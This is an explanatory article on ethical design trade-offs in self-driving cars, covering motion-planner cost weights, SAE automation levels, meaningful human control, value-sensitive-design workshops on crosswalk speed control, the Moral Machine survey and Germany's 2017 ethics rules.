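# Ethical design trade-offs in self-driving cars: autonomy, explicability and accountability

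## How a self-driving car decides, and what is asked of its decisions

A self-driving car is one that software can drive for at least part of a trip with little or no human help. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel in parts of several American cities. Its cars have driven more than 200 million miles autonomously, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla sells private owners software that steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads while the owner keeps watching. Engineers use the term "automated driving system" for hardware and software that do the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions.

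Driving involves many small decisions that affect other people, such as how much room to give a cyclist, how long to wait at a junction, and whether to cross a painted line to get past an obstacle. A human driver makes these decisions by habit, one at a time, and is personally responsible for the result. With an automated driving system, a company's engineers make many of them in advance for a whole fleet, and the people inside the car may have no say. The ethical debate centres on three demands. People should keep the power to decide what they hand over to a machine (autonomy). It should be possible to find out how the system works and who answers for it (explicability). When something goes wrong, an identifiable person or body should have to explain it and bear the consequences (accountability).

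### From the sensors to the steering

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling down a street with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them, and a delivery van has stopped ahead in the car's lane. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect the van, while satellite positioning and a stored map locate the car on the street. Software then merges the readings (sensor fusion) and identifies the van, the kerb, the solid line and a cyclist some way off in the other lane.

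A self-driving car's sensors can give conflicting readings. Holstein (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, describes a car in heavy weather whose radar shows a clear street while its camera detects an obstacle ahead. Someone has to decide beforehand how far to trust each reading, and a wrong choice can cause a crash. Ethical decisions begin even earlier, when the manufacturer chooses which sensors to buy. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, point out that lidar gave good data in most weather but was very expensive, so a manufacturer's decision to use cheaper sensors also affected how often the car would misread a street.

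The software then predicts what other road users will do. It estimates the probability that the van's driver has parked for the afternoon rather than only paused, and that the cyclist will hold a straight line. Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo combines fast- and slow-thinking AI to make these predictions.

The motion planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, takes over from there. It compares candidate trajectories, each of them a path with a speed at every point along it. One stops behind the van; another swings out over the line. A common way to compare them is to give each a cost and take the cheapest:

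cost = (weight × risk) + (weight × rule-breaking) + (weight × delay) + (weight × discomfort)

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay adds 1 point to a trajectory's score, crossing the solid line adds 100, and the risk of meeting someone in the other lane adds 5. The car chooses the trajectory with the lowest score. If the system expects the van to leave within a minute, waiting scores 60 and passing scores 105, so the car waits. If it expects the van to stay for five minutes, waiting scores 300, so the car goes round. The passenger sees none of these numbers. An engineer who wants the car never to cross the line merely to save time can raise the penalty to 10,000, or have the software discard, before scoring, every trajectory that crosses the line.

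Finally, the controls turn the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data. Holstein contrasts this kind of engineering problem with the philosopher's dilemma, which is designed so that every option is bad. In an engineering problem, some solutions always rank above others, though the ranking depends on weights that a person had to choose.

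AI Engineer, a conference for software engineers, describes Waymo's driving software as modular, with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. An end-to-end design replaces most of these parts with a neural network trained to turn sensor data into driving actions, with few or no hand-written steps in between. Tesla scrapped its older code in favour of this design, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the reason: "codifying human values was really difficult." For example, nobody can specify how much weight a car should give to a solid line when going round a van, for every street and every hour. A network trained on many human drivers in that situation learns a rough weighting without anyone having to specify it.

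To find out why a modular car acted as it did, an investigator can check separately whether the perception software detected the van, whether the prediction software expected it to move off, and what penalty the planner gave to crossing the line. An end-to-end model's decision is harder to explain because none of its many learned numerical values is the penalty for crossing the line.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best AI models hallucinate (produce false output with no sign of doubt) and a moving car cannot stop to try again. Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has a commercial interest in this warning, and the two companies' systems are more alike than the warning suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system built around one large model, and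 Waymo's researchers have also published EMMA, a network that maps raw camera data directly to planned trajectories. EMMA can also list the objects it has detected, which gives investigators a record to examine, but a correct list does not prove that the trajectory depended on it. The same doubt applies to newer driving models that give their reasons in words.

### Who is supposed to be watching

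How much this matters to the person in the driver's seat depends on the car's level of automation. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard most of the industry uses, defines six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if it cannot go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steering or speed | Driver | Driver |
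| 2 | Steering and speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | The whole driving task, in limited conditions | System | A person, when the system asks |
| 4 | The whole driving task, in limited conditions | System | System |
| 5 | The whole driving task, wherever a human could drive | System | System |

The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the human must keep watching throughout. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tells users of such features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering." At Level 3, the person may look away but must take the wheel when the system issues a request or when something, such as the suspension, has plainly broken. At Level 4, nobody in the car needs to watch or respond. Whenever the system cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition,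 such as a stable stop on the hard shoulder.

Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4 within a fixed operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the company designed the system for. Tesla sells its system to private owners as Level 2. Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3 in motorway traffic jams until January 2026, then withdrew it in favour of an upcoming Level 2 feature. No company has yet achieved Level 5.

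A car's automation level reflects what its manufacturer intended, and according to SAE International, no test can establish it. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep at the wheel still counts as the person ready to take over. Likewise, a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 when it carries a safety operator instructed to watch the road, as the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, did in 2018. The levels are technical categories rather than legal ones, so a court cannot determine who should pay from a car's level.

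### Autonomy, explicability, accountability

"Autonomy" has two senses in this debate, and more of one can mean less of the other. Machine autonomy is the extent to which the system decides without a human. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

Personal autonomy is people's power to decide for themselves. The most useful account of it for driving is in *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), for which a European expert committee compared 47 principles from six published sets of AI principles. Most of them fitted four older principles from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy and be just. The committee adjusted the principle of autonomy because patients usually lose their autonomy involuntarily, through incapacity,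 whereas people who use AI willingly give up some of their decisions. It defined autonomy as the power to decide which decisions to take and which to delegate, and added that people should be able to take back any delegated decision, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

This account is hard to apply to cars for two reasons. First, taking back control can be dangerous, so J3016 lets a Level 4 system delay handing it over, for example in the middle of a tight curve or in a fast convoy with small gaps between the vehicles. In a taxi without usable controls, the passenger may have only an emergency stop. Second, Floridi and colleagues note that society does not distribute the power to delegate equally. On a street this inequality is stark, because a cyclist in the opposite lane has no say in the passenger's decision to let the car drive.

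The committee added explicability to the four principles of medical ethics. It combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). The committee argued that the other principles depend on it. For instance, a person cannot sensibly decide whether to delegate driving to a machine without some knowledge of how it would drive.

Explanation and accountability can occur separately in practice, although the committee had understandable reasons to join them. A company can accept the blame for a crash that its own engineers cannot explain, and investigators can reconstruct a crash to the fraction of a second without finding anybody who has to answer for it. Accountability therefore needs separate treatment, and it is also distinct from the closely related concepts of responsibility and liability. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person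 deserves blame, which depends on what that person knew and could control. Liability is legal responsibility to pay or be punished for harm. A manufacturer may be liable for a faulty brake even if no employee did anything blameworthy, and the victim's family may receive a payment from the manufacturer's insurer but no explanation.

### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, think a human can still be morally responsible when the machine does the driving, under two conditions. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons. In their view, a human can have such control without steering, but being present is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

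Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts about its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A car would fail in the same way if it stopped for vans only because the vans in its training data had their hazard lights on.

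The two philosophers expect an automated car to obey all the traffic rules and sometimes to follow unwritten conventions that serve road users' interests, but not one driver's private reading of them. They add that a city can make tracking easier by changing its streets, for example with separate lanes that keep automated cars away from pedestrians and cyclists. They leave open whose reasons count and which conventions qualify. They concede that two people can accept the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a given car meets it, which limits its use as a test.

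Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to a person. A drunk driver may be in no state to make choices at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. For an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in its design or use to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly hold him or her to account for those effects.

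If nobody meets the tracing requirement when harm occurs, there is a responsibility gap, because no human had the knowledge and control that would make blame fair. The original example is military, but it applies easily to a Level 2 car. The programmers know the software's weak spots and assume that the driver will cover them. The driver accepts the duty to watch but overestimates the software. Tracing requires someone to both understand the software's limits and accept responsibility for covering them, and here nobody does both.

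Legislators can make someone liable by law, and that may be enough for compensation, because strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a conviction without them would be unfair and hard to secure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want new liability rules to be accompanied by training, licensing, and psychological evidence on whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do what designers expect of them.

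### Behind the van

In the earlier example of the car behind the delivery van, the law might forbid crossing the solid line on that street. The van's driver has gone, the opposite lane is clear, and most human drivers would already have edged round it.

The car could wait. No choice is easier to explain, and the company has broken no law. Companies have reason to like this answer. *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) examined 86 documents from 29 companies in the field and found that firms seemed to favour designs that keep their liability risk low by relying on rules and regulations. But waiting leaves the passenger and everyone behind stuck, and it ignores a convention that other road users depend on.

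Engineers could instead let the planner cross the line once the expected wait is long enough. This increases machine autonomy and gets the passenger moving, but it also means the company has decided in advance to break the law under certain conditions. If the car hits the cyclist, someone will have to defend the number that led it to cross rather than wait, and an end-to-end model may not have such a number.

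A button marked "go round" would let the passenger decide. This serves the passenger's autonomy and identifies who made the decision. But a passenger in the back seat may not see the oncoming lane and probably does not know how well the car detects bicycles, so the tracing condition fails even though it seems clear who is accountable.

The company could also put the question to a remote assistant, a person in a control room. J3016 describes a similar case, in which a Level 4 car cannot get past unannounced roadworks and a remote human gives it a new path to follow. The assistant is trained, identifiable and able to give reasons, but the passenger has no part in the decision, and the assistant can judge the road only from what the car transmits. Martinho and colleagues found that companies disagree about how much authority remote operators should have.

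## A pedestrian at the crosswalk: how engineers reason about an everyday decision

Someone at a car company chooses the numerical penalty for crossing a solid line or keeping a passenger waiting. In autumn 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked companies how they dealt with such choices. Its first policy on automated vehicles invited anyone building or testing them to send a voluntary letter covering fifteen topics, including "ethical considerations", meaning conflicts among values in the design. Some manufacturers and engineering bodies replied that it was unclear how to address this topic because no engineering method for it existed. The agency dropped the topic a year later, and some state transport departments and consumer groups asked the agency to restore it.

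Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, tried to supply the missing method. They began with value sensitive design, an approach in which designers list everyone a technology affects, what those people value, and where those values conflict. For example, engineers working on a mapping app want location data to improve a feature, but users expect privacy. Value sensitive design doesn't prescribe how to do this, and engineers want quick procedures that give consistent results, so Millar and colleagues turned it into a fixed series of short exercises that require little knowledge of ethics. They tried these out in seven sessions, five of them at a large technology firm, before studying one four-hour workshop at Stanford University.

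### The workshop, step by step

Sixteen people from the automated vehicle industry took part, most of them engineers. The researchers put them in groups of three or four and separated colleagues so that nobody would fall into their usual role. Each group had to decide what a car should do when it is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a road with a 25 mph limit, and a pedestrian standing at the edge has a 20% probability of entering the crosswalk. The groups received California's crosswalk law and charts of stopping distances and injuries. They had 15 minutes to propose a solution before anyone explained the method.

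After a short presentation, they started again with the people affected. Each group had five minutes to list stakeholders, with a target of at least 20, and then added names from the other groups' lists. They then picked three to five key stakeholders and wrote down each one's goals, which are concrete (such as crossing the street or getting home), and values, which are more abstract (such as mobility or legality).

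In the third exercise, the groups filled in the blanks in a sentence to say which value conflicts with which, and why. For example, the pedestrian's mobility conflicts with the passenger's mobility because neither can go first without holding up the other. The groups then tried to resolve one of their conflicts, and the workbook listed three ways to do it. Dissolution satisfies both values in full, as a footbridge over the road would. A compromise satisfies each partly, and a trade-off satisfies one at the other's expense. Finally, the groups sketched solutions and pitched them to the room.

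### The scene in numbers

A footbridge is no help to a car that is already 100 feet away, so the planner must compromise or trade off. At 25 mph the car covers 11.2 metres per second and will reach the crosswalk, 30.5 metres ahead, in 2.7 seconds. The distance it needs to stop depends on how hard it brakes:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, set 2 m/s² as the limit for comfortable braking. At that rate, ignoring system delay, the car needs about 31 metres to stop. It must start braking at once, and even then its nose will stop slightly over the edge of the crosswalk. At 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs only about 9 metres, so it can hold its speed for almost two seconds before braking.

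A third option is to slow gently to 15 mph and then decide. Slowing down takes 20 metres, and a hard stop from 15 mph takes only about 3 metres more, so the car can put off the final decision for 3.3 seconds.

| Choice | If the pedestrian stays put | If the pedestrian steps out | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently at once | The car has stopped for nobody | The car is already stopping | Pedestrian; also the passenger's comfort |
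| Slow to 15 mph, then decide | The car reaches the crosswalk about a second late | A hard stop works for the first 3.3 seconds | Pedestrian and passenger, each in part |
| Hold 25 mph, brake hard if necessary | Nobody loses any time | A hard stop works for the first 1.9 seconds | Passenger and following traffic |

One reason to hold speed is that the pedestrian stays put four times in five. Waiting also gives the sensors time to see what the pedestrian does. However, in the last 0.8 seconds before the car reaches the crosswalk, it can no longer stop in time. If the pedestrian is equally likely to step out at any moment of the approach, there is about a 6% chance that they will step out too late for the car to stop. No company could accept that risk at every crosswalk. Slowing to 15 mph shortens the dangerous period to about half a second, and a car at that speed does much less harm.

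The numbers also depend on the equipment. A half-second delay between seeing the pedestrian and braking uses up 5.6 metres, which rules out a gentle stop and cuts the time the car can wait from 1.9 seconds to 1.4. The 20% probability also comes from the prediction software. An engineer who wants to protect pedestrians without annoying passengers may achieve more with better prediction or faster brakes than with different weights, because a car that can predict earlier whether a pedestrian will cross can stop gently and only when necessary.

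### What the participants made of it

Before the exercises, some groups had written down a few values, and some had named the pedestrian and the people in the car as stakeholders. Afterwards, the lists were much longer. In the closing discussion, participants said they could use parts of the method at work and liked discussing the problem with people from other specialities. One had done stakeholder analysis before and admitted that it had been easy to favour one group implicitly. Having to name the conflict and then resolve it as a separate step made that harder.

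This is thin evidence that the method improves designs. It comes from a single session, and no control group spent four hours on the same problem without the method. The findings rest largely on the participants' own judgements, which they gave to the researchers who had designed the workshop. The stakeholder lists were longer partly because participants were told to name at least 20. Millar and colleagues also don't report any group's final design, so we can't tell whether any group designed its car to brake sooner.

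Participants had trouble with the method too. Several steps needed more examples, and one person found it much easier to name stakeholders than to say what each valued. Another complained that "there was no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". The researchers had deliberately left the selection open to stop everyone from choosing the obvious stakeholders, and thought engineers could benefit from practice in making uncomfortable decisions. But choosing three stakeholders out of 20 determines which conflicts a team will consider. A group that leaves out the driver behind, for example, may never ask whether a hard stop for the pedestrian will cause a rear-end collision.

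### From values to a speed controller

Two of the workshop's researchers, Sarah Thornton and Christian Gerdes, had already worked on building such values into a car. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) used a modified form of value sensitive design to build a speed controller for a partly hidden crosswalk. They wanted it to balance safety, legality and mobility, and they ran it in real time on a test car on a closed course.

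*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) describes an early version of a speed controller for a crosswalk where a large parked vehicle blocks the view and may hide a pedestrian. The controller treats this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. It estimates the probability that a pedestrian is crossing and updates it with each sensor reading, including how much of the road ahead the lidar cannot see. It then picks the speed with the highest expected reward, choosing from 0 to 100 percent of the desired speed in steps of ten.

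The rewards determine how much weight each value gets. In this version, the car earns 100 points for reaching the end of its path, which represents mobility. It loses 50 points for failing to yield to a pedestrian and 5 for going faster than 6 m/s (about 13 mph) when its view of the crosswalk is blocked.

In simulation, Thornton compared this controller with a simple one that slowed in proportion to how much of the road was hidden. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simple controller slowed down, sped up again as its view improved, and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The new controller slowed to about 2 m/s and crept up behind the parked vehicle until the car was too close to steer around it, partly because the steering software planned a shorter distance ahead at lower speeds. With the pedestrian in plain view, the car barely got past the parked vehicle and then stopped correctly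 at the crosswalk. Thornton judged the new controller too conservative when the pedestrian was hidden.

Early failures like this are a normal part of value sensitive design, in which designers are meant to build something, see whom it serves badly and revise it. In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) takes the crosswalk controller through two such rounds and runs both versions on the test car.

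Kapania and colleagues later compared two controllers. One was their version of Thornton's, which had separate reward terms for legality, safety, efficiency and smoothness. The other was a simpler design with four modes: drive on, yield gently, brake hard and speed up. The car speeds up if a pedestrian steps out when it can no longer stop, so that it clears the crosswalk quickly. Each controller kept a safe distance from the pedestrian in all 750 of its simulated crossings. But the simulated speed limit was only 4.5 m/s (10 mph), which makes stopping far easier than in the workshop's scene.

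The four-mode controller is easier to explain after the fact, because an investigator can see which mode the car was in and which condition put it there. But its conditions still contain value judgements. One design requirement, listed under efficiency, is to wait until a pedestrian starts to cross before yielding. By writing that into the specification, the engineers chose the bottom row of the table above: in the workshop's scene, where the pedestrian is standing still on the kerb, the car would hold 25 mph.

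The law does not settle the matter either. Kapania and colleagues count nine states, plus the District of Columbia, that require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk without signals, and another 19 that require them only to yield. Their controller has to define an occupied crosswalk differently from state to state, counting pedestrians across the full width of the road in California but only those in the car's half in Louisiana.

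### Arguing for a design

A company that has made such choices may have to defend them to a regulator or a court. Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander, who work on the safety of autonomous systems, proposed that the company prepare an ethics assurance case. The idea comes from the safety case, a document that engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power use to argue that a system is safe enough. They start with a broad claim and break it into narrower ones until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result. In an ethics assurance case, the company uses the same structure to argue that its design reflects a stated ethical position.

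A company might state that saving a passenger a few seconds at a crosswalk never justifies putting a pedestrian in more danger. It would then have to show that the planner's penalties reflect this rule, that the prediction software is good enough for the penalties to work, and that the car slowed down in tests when a pedestrian stood at the kerb. A critic could challenge any of these steps, and the company could not answer with a general assurance that it takes ethics seriously.

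An assurance case records why the team chose one design over another, whereas a workshop can end with a good discussion and no such record. But an assurance case has to start from an ethical position. A company could write a sound case for a car that always puts its passenger first, and it would show only that the car does what the company said it would.

### What experts would have the car do

To look for a position that specialists might share, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025). Twelve were from universities and six from industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain. The researchers first asked what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds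 of reasons, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort and local custom.

The experts then watched a video of a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. A double yellow line forbids overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. Those who predicted that the car would stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected it to overtake, often because they thought a human driver would lose patience and take the wheel. Only one expert, the sole legal specialist, said that the car *should* stay behind. Several said it should overtake, since following closely can make the cyclist nervous and hold up traffic.

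From these answers the researchers drew three guidelines:

- Safety always comes first.
- Where strict obedience to the law gets in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it stays fully safe.
- Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it needs a justification and tight limits.

The second guideline would let the car overtake, but the interviews support it less firmly than it may seem. The researchers asked what the car *would* do, and only some experts went on to say what it should do, so the answers can't be counted as votes for either option. The researchers also interviewed no one as a cyclist or a regulator, though the guidelines decide how much these people's interests count. "Safety first" doesn't settle the choice either, because some experts gave safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and others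 as a reason to pass.

### Scoring the stakeholders' reasons

The Delft group also turned such reasons into software, building on the tracking condition of meaningful human control. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that supervises a car behind a cyclist and continually scores how satisfied three people would be, from 0 to 1. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to make progress, and the cyclist wants room and dislikes being followed closely. If any score drops below 0.7, the planner must look for a new trajectory, and it may temporarily lower the penalty for entering a forbidden lane.

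Two of the scores work like this, once the car has crossed the centre line or the driver has spent more than ten seconds close behind the cyclist:

policymaker's score = e^(−0.2 × metres over the line)

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond the first ten)

In the simulation, the car with the ordinary planner obeyed the lane rule, followed the cyclist all the way and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the supervisor added, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and reached the goal in 18 seconds.

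An engineer can explain why this car overtook by pointing to the score that set off the change, which improves explicability. But the formulas contain a judgement that no policymaker made. Because both use the same factor of 0.2, a metre over the centre line counts as much as one more second of an impatient driver's time. If the distance is measured from the middle of the car, a car driving down the centre of a 3.5-metre oncoming lane would still score just over 0.7 with the policymaker, and the supervisor would not flag a problem. The researchers say that engineers can adjust these factors, but concede that the threshold only signals a problem and does not determine what to do when the reasons conflict.

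A companion study, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), had the software compare four trajectories for that decision: staying behind the cyclist, or overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. Each trajectory's total was a weighted sum of the average scores it received from each of the three people. With equal weights, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which trajectory was chosen.

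Oddly, a method meant to give the cyclist an equal say chooses the closest pass. One weakness is that it averages scores over the whole manoeuvre, so a brief but frightening moment can count for little. The researchers added a safeguard that lowers the total when the weights are very unequal. However, this factor multiplies all four totals by the same number, so for any given set of weights above zero it cannot change which trajectory is chosen. They acknowledge that the method does not determine which weights are right, and that a police officer may regard crossing the line as illegal whatever the distance.

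Suryana's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, combines these studies with user interviews and driving-simulator experiments. Measurements of driving behaviour partly showed whether a car was responding to people's reasons, but they could not establish whether responsibility for the outcome could be traced to anyone.

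## The Moral Machine and the argument over unavoidable crashes

A careful car can usually keep everyone safe at the crosswalk or behind the cyclist, and engineers mostly weigh small risks against delay. Much of the academic writing on self-driving cars is instead about dilemmas, situations in which every available action will probably hurt someone. Martinho and colleagues reviewed 238 academic articles on the ethics of these cars and found that more than half mentioned the thought experiment known as the trolley problem.

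The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think diverting it is right, or at least allowed. Yet almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the law professor William Widen points out that the original problem was to explain this difference. Philosophers use cases like these to test principles. For example, "save the most lives" matches most people's judgment about the trolley but not about the surgeon.

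Self-driving cars seemed to turn the thought experiment into an engineering task. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends, 2020) describes a car that must either hit a group of pedestrians who have run into the street or turn and kill someone on the pavement. A human driver would have almost no time to choose, but a company can decide months ahead what the car should do.

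### Forty million decisions

For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) launched a website in June 2016 that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one scene the brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. The site went viral and collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

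Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the software drew the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities. Two dilemmas tested each of six contrasts: humans and pets, larger and smaller groups, young and old, women and men, fit and less fit people, and people of higher and lower social status. The software also varied at random whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. Because of this random variation, the researchers could separate the effect of one factor from the rest. For age, they calculated:

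effect of age = probability of being spared if young − probability of being spared if old

The result was 0.49. Since one of the two groups always survives, participants must have saved the young in about three out of four dilemmas between young and old. That average could mean that nearly everyone leaned towards the young, or that half the participants always saved them and the other half ignored age. The site had no button for treating both groups alike, so a participant who objected to comparing ages still had to choose a group.

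Participants had even stronger preferences for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They spared babies, girls, boys and pregnant women most often, and they spared criminals less often than they spared dogs. Almost half a million people also filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices, and none of these traits reversed a preference.

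Nationality mattered more. The researchers compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some places under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Participants in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger preference for sparing women and the fit.

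Some of these differences were associated with social conditions. Participants from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may influence people's moral preferences. If so, a company that programmed its cars to follow average local preferences would build that inequality into them.

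The participants were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues think the sample resembles the internet-connected people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, and they warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what a society wants.

### What the German code forbids

While the website was still collecting answers, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published a report with 20 rules (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). According to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023), the report later helped prepare the way for Germany's 2021 statute.

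Rule 5 requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example with better brakes, defensive driving or a limit on where the car may go. When harm is unavoidable, rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property. According to rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission explains why by comparison with criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may find that the driver was not culpable. The court makes that judgement afterwards, knowing the circumstances, whereas a programmer would have to turn it into a general rule beforehand.

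Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with several of the Moral Machine preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gives rounded figures for most of the human results. The table compares the Moral Machine preferences with the German rules.

| Preference in the Moral Machine | Difference in probability of being spared | German rules of 2017 |
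|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | about 0.6 | Required |
| More lives over fewer | over 0.5 | Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Forbidden |
| Lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.3 to 0.4 | Not mentioned |
| Higher status over lower | about 0.3 | Forbidden, if status is a personal feature |
| Fit over less fit | about 0.2 | Forbidden |
| Women over men | about 0.1 | Forbidden |
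| Pedestrians over passengers | about 0.1 | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
| Staying on course over swerving | smallest of the nine | Not mentioned |

Rule 9 is hard to interpret because it forbids offsetting victims against one another but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. One way to reconcile the two is that such programming lowers everybody's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be, whereas offsetting means choosing a particular person to die for others. But code that steers towards the smaller group does both, since the engineer writes it in advance for everyone and it then picks out a particular person in a crash.

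The conflict over age is clearer. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, discussed the choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview headed "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Awad and colleagues predict that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They do not claim that governments must follow public preferences, but they add that people who dislike the rules may refuse to buy self-driving cars or to tolerate them on the roads. The same literature reports that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but would rather ride in one that protects its passengers.

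Widen objects that a poll cannot settle what is right. That is a good argument against programming cars to follow the survey results, but Awad and colleagues' prediction about public acceptance could be true even if the public is morally mistaken. A minister could keep rule 9 and use the survey to find out which parts of it need the most explaining.

### Do real crashes resemble trolley cases?

Martinho and colleagues set out the argument behind most of this literature as a series of steps:

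1. Self-driving cars ought to save lives.
2. They will still get into extreme traffic situations.
3. Some of these situations will require difficult moral decisions.
4. Such decisions resemble the trolley problem.
5. Some method, x, is the best way to make them.
6. Engineers can program x.
7. Therefore, they should program the cars with x.

Few people dispute that some crashes will still happen. Toyota has written that no automated system is likely to prevent them entirely. According to Martinho and colleagues, most of the disagreement is about the comparison with the trolley problem and the choice of method.

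*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* raises an earlier objection, based on vehicle dynamics, that the car has no difficult decision to make because the best response is always its best emergency stop. A tyre has limited grip, and any grip it uses for turning is not available for braking. If a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 9 metres for a hard stop and someone steps out 6 metres ahead, braking in a straight line still cuts the speed at impact to about 14 mph and removes two-thirds of the car's energy.

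"Always brake" is also easy to explain and lets other road users predict what the car will do. It works less well when the danger is moving towards the car. Martinho and colleagues cite the example of a bus that swerves into a self-driving car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can swerve and hit the side of the bridge, or it can brake and collide with the bus, but braking does not reduce the energy of the bus.

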